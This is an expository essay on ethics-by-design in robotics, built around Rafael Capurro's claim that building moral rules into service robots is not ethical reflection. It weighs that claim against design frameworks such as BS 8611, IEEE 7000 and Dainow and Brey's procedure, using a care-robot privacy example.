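# Ethics-by-design and ethical reflection on moral rules in robotics

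## Capurro's claim and the words it uses

Ethics-by-design is the attempt to make a machine's behaviour or effects morally acceptable through its design. In robotics the idea matters most for service robots, which work among people in homes, hospitals and care homes. In an interview that the robotics news site Robohub published on 14 February 2017, the philosopher Rafael Capurro disputed the idea that engineers who give such a robot good rules have built ethics into it.

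Capurro's interviewer was Yueh-Hsuan Weng, a co-founder of the ROBOLAW.ASIA initiative who was about to take up a post at Tohoku University in Japan. Weng (2017), in *Quest for Roboethics*, brought up BS 8611, a British standard that helps robot makers identify ethical hazards, and asked whether ethics by design might become crucial to future safety standards for service robots. Capurro did not answer yes or no. He replied that ethics by design "concerns moral (and legal) rules" but not "the ethical reflection on such rules nor their interpretation and application".

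So the term covers the rules themselves, but not the work people do in examining them, interpreting them, and deciding what they require in a given case. In this sentence, Capurro defined the term's scope without judging whether building rules into robots is a good idea. He then turned immediately to who is to blame when a robot causes an accident.

Capurro came to robots from philosophy and information science. He studied philosophy in Argentina, earned a doctorate at Düsseldorf in 1978 and a postdoctoral qualification in ethics at Stuttgart in 1989, and held a chair in information management and information ethics at Stuttgart Media University until 2009. In 1999 he founded the International Center for Information Ethics (ICIE), which grew into a network of about 300 people. His work on robots owes much to two European Union projects, which he recalls in *The Age of Artificial Intelligences*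 (Capurro, 2020). ETHICBOTS (2005–2008), led by the Naples philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, produced case studies on topics that included learning robots, military robots, surgical robots and robot companions. ETICA (2009–2011), led by Bernd Carsten Stahl, covered eleven emerging technologies, including robotics, and Capurro wrote its ethical evaluation with Michael Nagenborg.

### Ethos and mores

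In *Ethical Issues of Humanoid-Human Interaction*, Capurro (2019) describes morality as the customs and norms that underlie people's dealings with one another, whether or not anyone has spelled them out. He describes ethics as the critical reflection that lets people question those norms, and legal rules as well. The claim sounds close to a contradiction to anyone who uses "moral" and "ethical" as synonyms, because a robot with moral rules built in would then also have ethics built in.

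He links this usage to two old words for custom, the Greek *ethos* and the Latin *mores*. "Ethics" comes from the Greek word and "morality" from the Latin one. Because he offers the two words as equivalents in the interview, etymology alone does not explain the distinction, which comes from an academic tradition. Capurro (2007), in *Intercultural Information Ethics*, traces the idea of ethics as reflection on morality to Aristotle, whom he credits with founding the discipline, and reports that philosophers widely accept the idea. Aristotle reflected on more than a list of prohibitions. On Capurro's reading, ethos includes the ways human beings dwell in the world, and people reflect on it in search of a good life. Capurro (2019), in *Enculturating Algorithms*, uses the word for individual and social "ways of being" that people build up through their relationships. "Knock before you enter"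 is a small piece of an ethos in this sense. Someone who grew up with the custom usually also knows when knocking would be absurd, which the rule does not specify.

*The Field Since 1999*, an introduction to the field from Capurro's centre, ICIE, makes the same division: morals are customs and traditions, ethics is critical reflection on morals, and law consists of norms that a state or an international political body has formally approved. This helps explain the bracketed "(and legal)" in his answer to Weng. Law and custom get their authority from different sources, but for Capurro's purpose they belong together because both consist of rules that people can follow and also question.

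One reason to separate ethics from the rules in force is that customs can go wrong. Capurro told Weng that moral and legal rules work like a "symbolic immune system" for a society, a phrase he takes from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, and that such a system becomes dangerous when it is too rigid to adapt to new situations. On this picture, robot ethics resembles immunology because it monitors how well the rules work when people "inoculate" robots with them. If "ethics" meant the rules in force, there would be no word for this monitoring, and an engineer who copied a bad local custom into a machine would have met every ethical requirement.

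Capurro allowed that some rules for robots might become global standards, but he thought social expectations would vary with the setting, so someone would have to translate. Translating can be a practical job, but asking why people in a society have those expectations is a different kind of inquiry, which he thought led deep into traditions that took centuries to form.

Capurro's own sources show that his vocabulary does not translate perfectly. In his chapter on humanoids, he quotes the researcher Naho Kitano, who explains that *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, means the study of the community and of how to achieve harmony in human relationships, whereas Western ethics starts more from the individual. A Japanese reader might therefore expect ethical reflection on a robot to start from the community. But *rinri* is also a study, so the distinction between having customs and examining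 them seems to hold in Japanese too.

Following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Capurro treats ethics as part of the process in which people show one another respect or disrespect, and he concludes that no unbiased ethical observer exists. The people who reflect on a rule are those who live under it, and they bring their own biases to that reflection.

### Four things people do with a rule

Capurro's sentence mentions reflection, interpretation and application. It also presupposes a fourth activity, encoding, because somebody has to turn the rules into conditions, thresholds, priorities or training targets that a robot can act on.

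Capurro gives no worked example in the interview, but his writings on care robots and on privacy together provide one. Suppose a nursing home buys a robot that helps residents wash, dress and get out of bed, and the management tells the supplier that the robot must respect each resident's privacy.

The supplier's engineers first encode the instruction. They might switch the camera off in the bathroom, make the robot knock and wait ten seconds at a bedroom door, restrict its logs to nursing staff, and let a fall alarm override all these settings. A tester can check that each setting works, but can't determine by testing the camera whether the settings amount to respect for privacy.

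That depends on interpretation, which means settling a rule's meaning, including its scope, purpose and exceptions. Privacy might protect a resident only from people seeing her undressed, or it might extend to how often she gets up at night. Her daughter might or might not count as an outsider. In a project on internet privacy for acatech, the German academy of science and engineering, Capurro and two colleagues argued that people ascribe privacy in ways that depend on the social and cultural context, and that it is not a property of things, data or persons. If Capurro is right, examining the data more closely will not settle these questions. His chapter on humanoids draws on Helen Nissenbaum's similar idea of privacy as "contextual integrity", according to which information is subject to the norms of the setting it belongs to. For example, the nurse can properly learn that a resident refused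 her lunch, but the woman in the next room probably should not.

Application is deciding what a rule requires in a particular case. At three in the morning, the resident has been in the bathroom for forty minutes. She does not answer when the robot calls, and the fall alarm has not gone off. The night nurse, alone on another floor, can have the camera turned on. The nurse and her colleagues may fully agree on what privacy means and that an emergency is an exception, but still disagree about whether this is an emergency. The nurse may know, for example, that this resident often sits there when she cannot sleep.

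In ethical reflection, people ask whether an accepted moral rule is justified and whether to keep, change or drop it. Perhaps the home lets relatives read the robot's logs because staff have always told families how a resident is doing. Someone could ask whether that was ever a good custom and whether the resident should decide who reads about her nights. They could go further and ask whether a machine with a camera should help anyone wash. Adjusting the alarm threshold would not settle these questions, because choosing any threshold means accepting the home's rule.

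Interpretation and application are easy to confuse, and they differ mostly in how general they are. A ruling that the daughter counts as an outsider still holds next week, while the nurse's decision about the camera applies to one night. In practice each influences the other, since a bad night may lead the home to revise its interpretation of the rule.

Encoding is harder to separate from interpretation. The engineers who turned the camera off in the bathroom and left it on in the bedroom had already taken a view of what privacy covers, whether or not they noticed. The four terms therefore mark four different questions, and one person may answer several of them in an afternoon. A critic could object that if designers interpret rules whenever they encode them, design includes interpretation, and Capurro's sentence looks wrong as it stands. His best reply is that the engineers interpreted the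 rule months before the night in question, and the nurse still needs to interpret it herself. The strength of that reply depends on how much of her judgement the engineers could have supplied in advance.

### A brief remark and the reasoning behind it

Capurro does not oppose built-in rules. He told Weng that people who want machines to act ethically have to provide them with moral and legal rules of some kind, and added, "We are responsible for their formulation, fixation and interpretation." Formulation means putting the rule into words, and fixation is close to what encoding means here. Interpretation is also one of the activities he places outside ethics by design. The two statements are consistent if he means that people must still do whatever design does not cover, and that they are responsible for it as well as for the rest.

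Capurro's concern with responsibility goes back to his time on ETHICBOTS. In *Ethics and Robotics*, Capurro (2009) called human responsibility a fundamental issue for any ethical inquiry into such technology. A decade later, in his chapter on humanoids, he still accepted built-in rules, but he would let a robot make decisions only within a given context, on the basis of behavioural rules, and with the prior informed consent of the person it deals with.

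Capurro makes his claim about ethics by design in a single sentence, but the rest of his answer to Weng gives the core of a reason for it. He says that nobody can foresee every situation, so people who fix rules are selecting situations, and dilemmas arise when the rules do not match what happens. He does not connect this reasoning to reflection, interpretation and application individually, but his other answers and his writings help to fill in those connections.

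The closest parallel to the claim comes earlier in the same conversation, when Weng asked how people can regulate "robo-morality". Capurro replied that this means developing standards for robot behaviour in different contexts and cultures. He distinguished this from sustained ethical scrutiny of how a society develops and uses robots, which he called a larger research issue. He also called machine ethics an oxymoron if the phrase means that machines do the reflecting. He had already made a similar complaint in *The Quest for Roboethics* (Capurro, 2011), where he observed that the debate sometimes blurs thinking ethically about robots with trying to make robots think ethically.

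The two 2019 papers repeat the main premises of the interview and tie them more closely to interpretation. In the chapter on humanoids, Capurro holds that designers can codify selected moral rules in algorithms, and that ethical and legal values need interpretation in light of the situations they are supposed to govern. In *Enculturating Algorithms*, he returns to the dilemmas and writes that they arise when unforeseeable situations call for an interpretation of the rules inside the machine.

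The argument is roughly that designers build in a selection of rules in a fixed form, but what those rules require depends on situations, and the designers cannot know all of these beforehand. A robot can also follow the rules perfectly without anyone having asked whether they are good. So even when a robot has moral rules built in, people still have to interpret, apply and examine them.

A critic might argue that well-made rules fail to cover a situation less often than Capurro supposes, or that a machine could do part of the interpreting. One could also accept the whole argument and still object to the sentence he gave Weng, because "ethics by design" can also mean organising design work so that the team raises and answers ethical questions as it goes along. Such a team may well debate whether the nursing home's privacy rule is a good one, which is ethical reflection on a moral rule by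 Capurro's own definition.

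## What "ethics-by-design" refers to

The term "ethics by design" can be used in a rule sense or a process sense. In the rule sense, engineers put moral or legal rules into a machine to govern what it does, as when a team programs a nursing-home robot never to film in a bathroom. In the process sense, the term describes how a team organises its work, as when a team, before programming anything, spends a week asking residents and night staff what they would mind a robot seeing. Capurro's reply to Weng fits the rule sense much better.

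In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, the philosopher Peter Asaro distinguishes at least three meanings of "ethics in robotics": an ethical system inside the robot, the ethics of its designers and users, and the ethics of how people treat it. The rule sense of ethics by design concerns the system inside the robot, and the process sense concerns the conduct of the designers. Neither has much to do with how people treat robots, so a team could practise ethics by design in both senses without ever asking whether it matters if a resident kicks the robot.

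Vincent Müller makes a similar division in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. He discusses AI systems as objects (tools that people make and use) and separately as subjects, which might have an ethics of their own. The robot is treated as an object in the process sense of ethics-by-design, but at least begins to be treated as a subject in the rule sense.

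Asaro wanted one framework for all three meanings because he saw robots as parts of socio-technical systems, which include the people around the machine. He argued that even when a robot learns its ethical rules, the designers of the learning method remain responsible for how well it works. When designers build ethical reasoning into a robot, he also wanted to know whose principles they used, for what purpose and in whose interests. Those questions are about people, so anyone who works on ethics by design in the rule sense has to consider the process sense fairly soon.

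### The robot as an ethical agent

The standard definition of the rule sense came out of a workshop that multi-agent systems researchers held in October 2017. *Ethics by Design* (Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues, 2018) includes under the term both technical work that gives autonomous agents the ability to reason about the ethical aspects of their decisions and technical work that guarantees their behaviour stays within given moral bounds.

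The nineteen authors distinguish design from regulation through laws and standards, and cover only design. They also describe two arrangements for machines that cannot reason ethically. A human supervisor can watch the machine and step in, or engineers can control its surroundings so tightly that it has no moral decisions to make, as on a smart highway where the road equipment controls the cars. In ethics by design, however, "the AI system is the ethical agent itself".

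The philosopher James Moor proposed four classes of ethical agent in 2006, and the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield applied them to robots in *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015).

- An ethical impact agent is any machine that people can evaluate for its ethical consequences. Winfield puts most robots here. A robot vacuum cleaner that frightens the cat would be an example.
- An implicit ethical agent has a design that avoids bad effects. Winfield's example is a robot that detects a person walking in front of it and stops.
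- An explicit ethical agent can reason about ethics. Winfield claims this status for his own "Asimovian" robot, which simulates the consequences of each action open to it and then chooses one by fixed rules for minimising harm.
- A full ethical agent makes moral judgements and can justify them. Winfield knows of no robot that qualifies, only adult humans of sound mind.

The definition from the workshop covers the two middle classes. A robot whose camera switches off at the bathroom door does no reasoning, but it is an implicit agent because it stays within moral bounds. Dignum and colleagues mostly have in mind a more ambitious machine that evaluates the moral and social consequences of its decisions and explains its behaviour in moral terms. Such a machine is at least an explicit agent. It also does more than Winfield's robot, which he calls an "ethical zombie" because it cannot justify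 its choices afterwards.

An explicit agent reasons about ethics, and if that reasoning counted as what Capurro calls ethical reflection, his claim would fail even for the rule sense. Winfield's robot is a poor example for that argument because its reasoning is closer to applying a rule than to examining one. It works out which action causes least harm, but it cannot evaluate whether least harm is the right aim, since its builders settled that. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom Winfield consulted, was willing to call the robot ethical in a limited sense because it takes into account one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of an action. She did not think this amounted to choosing the right action all things considered.

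Even some of the workshop's participants had doubts about the rule sense. Dignum and colleagues complain that most research on norm-following agents assumes fixed norms, even though technology keeps changing society's norms. They want methods for finding out what people's norms are and for revising them. Another participant, Gonzalo Génova, objected to treating ethical behaviour as obedience to a code of conduct, whether programmers write the code or a machine infers it from labelled examples. He thought this left out the more basic ability to recognise a human being as worthy of respect.

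Maite Lopez-Sanchez instead described how software could choose the norms. People first specify which moral values each candidate norm promotes (e.g. wearing dark clothes at a funeral promotes respect) and how they rank those values. A program then treats the choice of norms as an optimisation problem, which a standard linear-programming solver can handle. This automates a step that looks much like ethical reflection. But the solver takes the ranking as given, so someone who thinks the home ranks efficiency too high above privacy has to argue with the people who supplied it.

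In a note in *What Does “Ethical by Design” Mean?*, Nurock, Chatila and Parizeau (2021) remark that the 2018 paper appears to conflate ethics by design with the question of whether people can and should build ethically aware agents. This is fair to the paper's definition and its stated central question, but less fair to the workshop as a whole. Raja Chatila, an author of both texts, had separated the question of how to develop such systems by a responsible method from whether to embed ethical reasoning in their decisions, and Marlies van Steenbergen had spoken about the ethics of the design process. The participants therefore knew that ethics by design could refer to the design process, but they did not include this meaning in their definition.

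### Ethics as part of the design work

The process sense has two main precursors. One is privacy by design, which Ann Cavoukian promoted as privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, and summed up in seven principles. She wanted engineers to anticipate privacy problems and make the protective setting the default, instead of repairing the damage later. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has since adopted a version of this approach as a duty of data protection "by design and by default". Ethics by design extends the approach from privacy to other values.

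Ethics-by-design also draws on value sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman introduced in the 1990s. Its practitioners ask which values a technology affects, study what those values mean to the people concerned, and examine how technical features support or undermine them. They consider people whom the technology affects indirectly as well as its users. In the nursing home, that would include the daughter who is recorded on camera when she visits. Dignum and colleagues recommend related methods, called "Design for Values", because these make values explicit and link them to norms and then to what the system does.

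Brandt Dainow and Philip Brey built a full procedure on this idea in *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), drawing on two European research projects, SHERPA and SIENNA. They wrote it at the request of the European Commission for researchers whose projects involve AI, including robotics. The document is not official EU guidance, and applicants for EU research funding do not have to follow it. The definition in AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) is consistent with theirs and covers a system's design, development and monitoring.

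The procedure starts from six principles: respect for human agency, privacy and data governance, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability and oversight. Developers turn each principle into requirements and each requirement into tasks, fit the tasks into their existing development method, and choose tools for carrying them out. One transparency requirement, for example, is that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. During design, developers check that users could not mistake any part of the system for a human, and during testing they find out whether users understand what they are talking to.

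Dainow and Brey spread the tasks over six phases, which a team may repeat or rearrange.

1. Objectives. The team compares the purpose of the system with the six principles and asks outsiders with a stake in it which ethical issues they see. For a care robot these would be residents, relatives and staff. If the purpose is fundamentally incompatible with the principles, the project should not go ahead.
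2. Requirements. The team checks its specifications and planned resources against the ethical requirements. Dainow and Brey recommend an assessment of ethical risks, if possible by an ethicist, and a plan that names who will carry out and monitor each later task.
3. High-level design. The team adds functions that the robot would not need for its job, such as a record of its decisions for people to review. If it takes voice commands and could injure someone, it must also respond to a spoken emergency stop.
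4. Data. The team assumes that its data are biased or incomplete until it has shown otherwise, and documents what it corrects.
5. Detailed design and development. The team builds the system, checks the algorithms for bias and records how it met the ethical requirements.
6. Testing. The team treats a departure from an ethical requirement as seriously as a software bug. It also asks the people it consulted whether the system takes proper account of their values and needs.

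IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, is similar to this procedure but does not start from a set list of values. To conform, an organisation has to explore how and where people will use the system, identify the stakeholders, and work out with them which values are at stake and which matter most. The team considers the system from the standpoint of several ethical theories, including utilitarianism and the ethics of duty. It then derives requirements from the values, designs the system to reduce the risk of violating those values, and keeps records that let others trace a feature back to the value behind it. IEEE 7000 contains no moral rules for a robot to follow, and a company could conform to it while building a robot that cannot reason about ethics.

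A procedure of this kind is only useful if developers can work with it. Raper and Coeckelbergh (2022) complained that none of the existing approaches was both rigorous and practical, and that they seemed out of step with how people develop software. Dainow and Brey had anticipated the second complaint. In earlier versions of their approach, they showed how to fit the tasks into common methods such as Agile, in which teams build software in short repeated cycles. This means a team could fit the tasks in, but it doesn't tell us whether teams with a deadline do so.

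### BS 8611 and the question Capurro answered

Two months before he brought up BS 8611 in the interview, Weng had described it in Robohub's *How do we regulate robo morality* as guidelines for identifying ethical hazards and reducing the associated risks to acceptable levels.

He was referring to BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016). BSI, the British standards body, published this edition on 30 April 2016 and withdrew it on 27 March 2023. The current edition, BS 8611:2023, is still guidance. According to BSI (2023), the revision updated the table of hazards and two other parts of the text so that users can identify ethical risks better.

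A manufacturer that follows BS 8611 first looks for physical, psychological and social hazards to any people or animals the robot is likely to affect. It then estimates the ethical risk, which *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) defines as a possible ethical harm arising from exposure to a hazard. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a clause-by-clause account on the trade site MachineBuilding.net, describes the remaining steps. Designers should make the risks as low as is reasonably practicable, preferably through the design itself and otherwise through safeguards. They should then check the result, using methods such as software verification, user trials and legal assessment. As a general principle, a robot should pose no greater ethical risk than a human operator doing the same thing.

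BS 8611 is advice, and a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it. People carry out the ethical risk assessment it describes. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) compare this kind of assessment to what research ethics committees do, and they try it out on an imaginary robot teddy bear to show that it can lead designers to change a product. Part of BS 8611 draws on five Principles of Robotics from an earlier British workshop. The participants worded those principles to govern people, not robots, as Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics* explains.

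The assessment can still lead to rules inside the robot. One hazard in the 2016 table is that a robot might trust a human inappropriately, which could let the wrong person control it. The suggested remedy is a model of appropriate human control. In a nursing home, engineers might implement this as a rule about whose orders the robot obeys, so that a visitor cannot send it into somebody else's bedroom. The drafters also discuss an optional "ethical verification system", which would run separately from the robot's main controls and monitor the ethical outcomes of its actions. Several such systems could run side by side, such as one for privacy and another for the environment, and someone would then have to decide what happens when their outputs conflict.

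Capurro's reply does not describe BS 8611 very well. He spoke of rules for robots, while the standard mainly advises people on how to look for harm and reduce it. But Weng had asked about ethics by design and future standards, and Capurro was answering the part about ethics by design. Dignum and colleagues would not have counted BS 8611 as ethics by design either, because they class standards as regulation.

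However, the 2016 edition favours Capurro in defining ethics as a "common understanding of principles that constrain and guide human behaviour", which he would call morality. A manufacturer could complete the whole assessment using the common understanding of the day, compare the robot with a human carer, and never ask whether that understanding was sound or the carer's usual practice acceptable. Some manufacturers will ask anyway, particularly if they follow the advice to engage with the public. The standard lists sixteen organisations that can help with this.

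### When designers deliberate

The main objection to Capurro is that good design processes include the activities he left out. Dainow and Brey want a team to consider at the outset whether it should build the system at all, and they remind developers that "Not everything that can be done should be done." Under IEEE 7000, the team and the stakeholders work out which values matter most before anyone writes a requirement. If the residents say in such a meeting that they dislike the custom of showing families the robot's logs, and the home drops it, then ethical reflection has happened as part of the design work. If the meeting also settles whether a daughter counts as an outsider, the design work includes interpretation too.

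His best reply is to point to what the team finally produces. Dainow and Brey supply a checklist with "yes" and "no" columns, and the "no" column has room to explain how the team will deal with the risk. One item is whether the system takes the welfare of all stakeholders into account. The residents may have spent an afternoon disagreeing about privacy, but the programmers receive a list of requirements, and the robot runs on their interpretation of that list. If a case comes up that nobody discussed, the robot has no access to the residents' arguments.

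*Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione, 2021) takes a more open-ended approach. It calls for interdisciplinary teams to apply ethical frameworks with attention to context and to keep developing the principles as technology changes. Yet it too centres on a list, a long table of requirements ranging from safety to social trust. When its three authors independently ranked the requirements for different kinds of robot, they disagreed about which mattered more. Three people are a tiny sample, but their disagreement suggests that teams using the list will have to set their own priorities.

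The reply does not make Capurro's sentence true as he spoke it, because a discussion that ends in a list still took place. The list need not be final either. Dainow and Brey recommend monitoring after release and a channel for ethical complaints, because a system's full ethical character may not be clear until people use it. Nurock, Chatila and Parizeau quote David Collingridge, a writer on the control of technology, who explains why this matters. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee what will need changing. By the time people know, changing it is expensive and slow. If the process stops on the day of delivery, it misses what the nursing home then begins to learn about living with the robot.

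Processes also differ in how far the reflection goes. Under IEEE 7000, the choice of values is open to discussion. Dainow and Brey treat their six principles as settled and count any system that violates them as unethical. A team following their approach can question its robot's purpose or a custom of the home, but has no step at which to question the principles. In the process sense, Capurro was therefore wrong to say that ethics by design does not concern reflection or interpretation, though how much of either occurs depends on the procedure and the people using it. His claim holds for what the team leaves inside the robot. A nurse on night duty gets the camera settings, and unless somebody wrote down the reasons for them, she has to work out what they were meant to protect.

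## Ethics as reflection on moral rules

When the night nurse works out what the camera settings were meant to protect, she is interpreting them. She starts to reflect, in Capurro's sense, when she asks whether the home ought to protect that at all. Her behaviour might not change, because she could decide the rule is good and keep leaving the camera off, as the robot does.

She would, however, have a reason for the rule and have examined it. A new carer follows many rules without knowing why they exist, simply because her colleagues do. Suppose the staff discuss the custom of letting relatives read the robot's logs and keep it because families worry. They can then see that the custom has little point for a resident whose family never asks about her, and that a resident's own objection might outweigh a family's worry. Before the discussion, they had no grounds for treating either resident differently.

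Stahl's *Teaching Ethical Reflexivity in Information Systems* distinguishes four levels, from moral intuition through explicit morality and ethical theory to meta-ethical reflection. A nurse who feels uneasy when a daughter scrolls through the logs has a moral intuition, and the home's written privacy policy is explicit morality. An argument that the residents' autonomy justifies the policy belongs to ethical theory, and asking what could make such an argument correct is meta-ethics. Capurro's "reflection" covers roughly the last two levels, while a robot with built-in rules has explicit morality at most.

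### Luhmann, Foucault and Hart

Capurro takes part of his view from Luhmann. In his 1989 speech accepting the Hegel Prize, published in Luhmann and Spaemann's *Paradigm lost*, Luhmann defined morality as the whole set of conditions under which people respect or disrespect one another at a given time. People usually mention these conditions only when there is trouble. Sosoe (2021), in *Éthique et valeurs dans la théorie sociologique de Niklas Luhmann*, explains that this respect differs from recognition for doing a job well. For example, a carer who reads residents' letters loses her colleagues' respect even if she makes beds faster than any of them.

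Luhmann explicitly declined to define morality as the area where certain norms, rules or values apply, which fits awkwardly with Capurro's talk of giving robots moral rules. On Luhmann's definition, a robot that knocks has only a rule about doors, and morality arises only when people think less of someone who enters without knocking. Luhmann also held that moral communication is symmetrical, so whoever sets a condition of respect is bound by it too. A resident may curse a robot that bursts into her room, but the robot has no standing among the residents to lose. Capurro seems to agree, since he told Weng that machines, unlike humans, do not deal with others with the possibility of respect or disrespect.

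For Luhmann, ethics is the theory that reflects on morality, and it should also warn people against morality. Sosoe explains that appeals to values start conflicts, and that they block discussion because the speaker presumes everyone already accepts the value. Stegmaier (1998), in *Niklas Luhmanns Systemtheorie und die Ethik*, reports that Luhmann called morality a highly infectious object, which people should touch only with gloves and sterile instruments. Capurro, by contrast, compares moral rules to an immune system. If a robot told a resident that it was wrong to refuse her tablets, an ethicist following Capurro would examine the rule behind the remark, and one following Luhmann would also ask whether moral pressure belonged in the conversation.

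Neither thinker expects ethics to provide morality with an unshakeable foundation. Stegmaier concludes from Luhmann's work that ethics should instead free people to see their moral distinctions as decisions that each of them must answer for in each case. Dallmann (1998), in *Niklas Luhmann's Systems Theory as a Challenge for Ethics*, finds problems in Luhmann's theory when he applies it to risk and responsibility, and wants ethics to reflect more consistently on its own social basis.

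In *Towards an Ontological Foundation of Information Ethics*, Capurro (2006) borrows the term "problematisation" from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. It refers to a situation in which some behaviour becomes a problem and people begin to reflect on it. Foucault's example is *parrhesia*, or frank speech at the speaker's own risk, in ancient Athens. Telling the truth became a problem there when the city's democratic institutions were in crisis, and aristocrats and ordinary citizens disputed how democracy, freedom and truth were related. Capurro generalises from this example to describe ethics as the problematisation of morality.

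This explains, as Luhmann's definition does not, why a robot can turn an accepted custom into a moral problem. Keeping families informed may have troubled nobody when it meant a few words from a nurse at the door, but it becomes a problem when a machine logs every trip to the bathroom. Designers may not foresee this, as Collingridge warned. In *Information Technology and Technologies of the Self*, Capurro also draws on Foucault's distinction between a morality oriented towards codes and one oriented towards the self, meaning the kind of person someone tries to become. An engineer could program a moral code into a robot, but it is hard to see what programming the other kind of morality would involve.

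In the 1960s, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished positive morality from critical morality in a dispute about whether the criminal law should enforce a society's morals. Positive morality is the morality a group actually accepts and shares. Critical morality consists of the general principles people use to criticise social institutions, including positive morality. Positive morality is close to what Capurro calls morality, but critical morality differs from his ethics, which is an activity rather than a body of principles.

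The difference matters because people can write principles down. Reformers have often used the principle of minimising suffering against established customs, and an engineer could try to give this principle to the nursing-home robot. The robot would then contain a piece of critical morality in Hart's sense, but for Capurro it would have one more rule for people to examine, like the harm-minimising rule in Winfield's robot. Capurro is also cautious about where critical principles come from. In his paper on intercultural ethics, he holds that universal principles can rest only on a permanent critical exchange between cultures, and he treats universality as an ideal that guides the exchange.

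### Two readings of "ethics of robots"

"Ethics of robots" can mean that people think ethically about robots (the objective genitive) or that robots do the ethical thinking (the subjective genitive). "The criticism of the ministers" is ambiguous in the same way, because the ministers may be receiving the criticism or making it. Capurro told Weng that the "of" in "ethical hazards of robots" was objective, and in his survey of roboethics he cites debates about "moral machines" as a place where people blur the two readings.

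Roboethics, a term that Capurro credits to the engineer Gianmarco Veruggio, is ethics of robots on the objective reading, in which people reflect on robots. Gießler and Franzke (2024), in *The Role of Ethics in Shaping Robotics Development*, describe this work in practice. Their team advises robotics projects in a research programme of the Baden-Württemberg Stiftung, a German foundation. At the opening meeting in June 2023, they found the engineers curious but unsure how ethics could help them program algorithms and build robots. They answer in part that ethicists can ask "why this and no other technology?" They see care robots as a case where people seek a technical solution to a social problem, and they want to know which values the engineers and the users each bring to it.

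Neither reading covers a machine that acts on moral standards without reflecting on them. Capurro is aware of this possibility, since he contrasts "machines with an ethical code" with more ambitious moral machines. He considers the latter less important in practice than the ethical questions that human-robot interaction already raises. But much of the work on machine ethics concerns machines with some kind of code, so an objection to machines that reflect does not apply to it.

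### The oxymoron argument

Capurro's objection to machine ethics in the interview with Weng has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Ethics is critical reflection by members of a human society on the customs that underlie their life together.
2. A machine that people have supplied with moral rules does not reflect in this way.
3. So "machine ethics", if it means reflection by machines, is an oxymoron.

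An oxymoron in this sense is a contradiction in terms, so the conclusion has to follow from the meanings of the words. If the argument relies on the word "human", the conclusion follows from the first premise alone, because a robot is not a member of human society in the intended sense, however well it reasons. The second premise is then unnecessary. If we drop "human", the argument needs the second premise, but that premise is a claim about how certain machines work, so it could show at most that those machines do no ethics.

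Capurro also told Weng that robots able to reflect critically on who they are belong to science fiction. This remark fits the weaker conclusion better than it fits the charge of contradiction, because a novelist can describe such a robot but not a contradiction like a married bachelor.

The first premise is partly a stipulation. Capurro follows a long tradition in using "ethics" to mean reflection on customs, but others use the word differently. Génova and colleagues point out in *Do androids dream of being good people?* that no proposed distinction between "ethics" and "morality" has won universal agreement. One common distinction takes morality to be a society's actual mores and ethics to concern what is really right or wrong. A researcher who uses "machine ethics" to mean the study of machines that behave well is therefore not contradicting herself.

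The restriction to members of a human society needs a defence, and Luhmann's account suggests one. If morality exists in the respect that people give and withhold, and ethics is part of the same process, then a machine outside that process has nothing at stake in it. But outsiders often criticise customs well. A visitor from abroad may notice on her first day that the staff discuss residents' illnesses in front of them. Capurro's intercultural ethics depends on such comparisons. Unlike a robot, the visitor is answerable for what she says, but this seems a better reason to deny that the robot is responsible for its criticism than to deny that it is criticising.

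The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn avoids the quarrel by using two terms. She calls the attempt to give machines moral capacities "artificial morality" and treats it as a branch of AI. Machine ethics is the philosophical study of the questions that artificial morality raises. In its narrow sense, it covers which moral standards people should implement, for example whether a machine should follow utilitarian principles or duties, or reason from cases without principles. In its wide sense, it covers whether artificial morality is good at all, where people should not use it, and which decisions they should not delegate.

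A care robot raises questions for machine ethics in both the narrow and the wide sense. The narrow sense covers how long the robot should wait before alerting the relatives of someone who has not moved for a while, and the wide sense covers whether a machine should make this decision at all. Humans do the reflecting in both cases, so Misselhorn's machine ethics is not an oxymoron, and it fits what Capurro was willing to call machine ethics, namely human reflection on machines.

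Misselhorn's work makes the second premise harder to defend on general grounds. On a standard philosophical theory, a reason for action combines a belief with an attitude in favour of something, such as a desire. Misselhorn discusses the view that a machine could have internal states that play the same roles. A robot might have one state that functions like wanting a resident to be safe and another that functions like believing she has fallen. If such states are enough for acting on a moral reason, the robot can do so without consciousness. It still has not asked whether the resident's safety should outweigh her privacy. But someone who accepts functional substitutes for beliefs and desires would need a further argument to rule out one for asking that question.

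### Principles derived from cases

The second premise is about machines that people have supplied with rules, but some researchers try to avoid writing the rules themselves. Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson began such a programme in about 2004, partly to show that machines can represent and compute ethics. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a conversation with two Greek philosophers, they explain why they reject fixed rankings like Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, in which the first law always takes priority over the second. They follow the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that moral duties are "prima facie", meaning that every relevant duty counts but a stronger one can override it in a particular situation.

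Without a fixed ranking of duties, the machine needs another way to settle conflicts between them. The Andersons start from cases where ethicists agree on the right answer and derive a principle that resolves those conflicts the same way. The machine then uses the principle to rank its possible actions.

Suppose ethicists agree that a robot should accept a resident's refusal of a mild painkiller but tell the nurse if she refuses a heart drug, and they agree on a few dozen similar cases. From these cases, a program might derive the principle that a refusal stands unless the likely harm reaches a certain level, and apply it to a drug the ethicists never discussed. Nobody wrote this principle into the program, and the ethicists might learn something from seeing it spelled out. Susan Anderson thinks machine ethics can make people clearer about ethics in this way and perhaps inspire them to behave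 better.

She also opposes building all human values into machines, because people are prone to behave unethically. The Andersons can therefore partly answer the worry that a machine would merely copy custom. They use the judgement of people who have thought about the cases, and that judgement may differ a good deal from what carers usually do.

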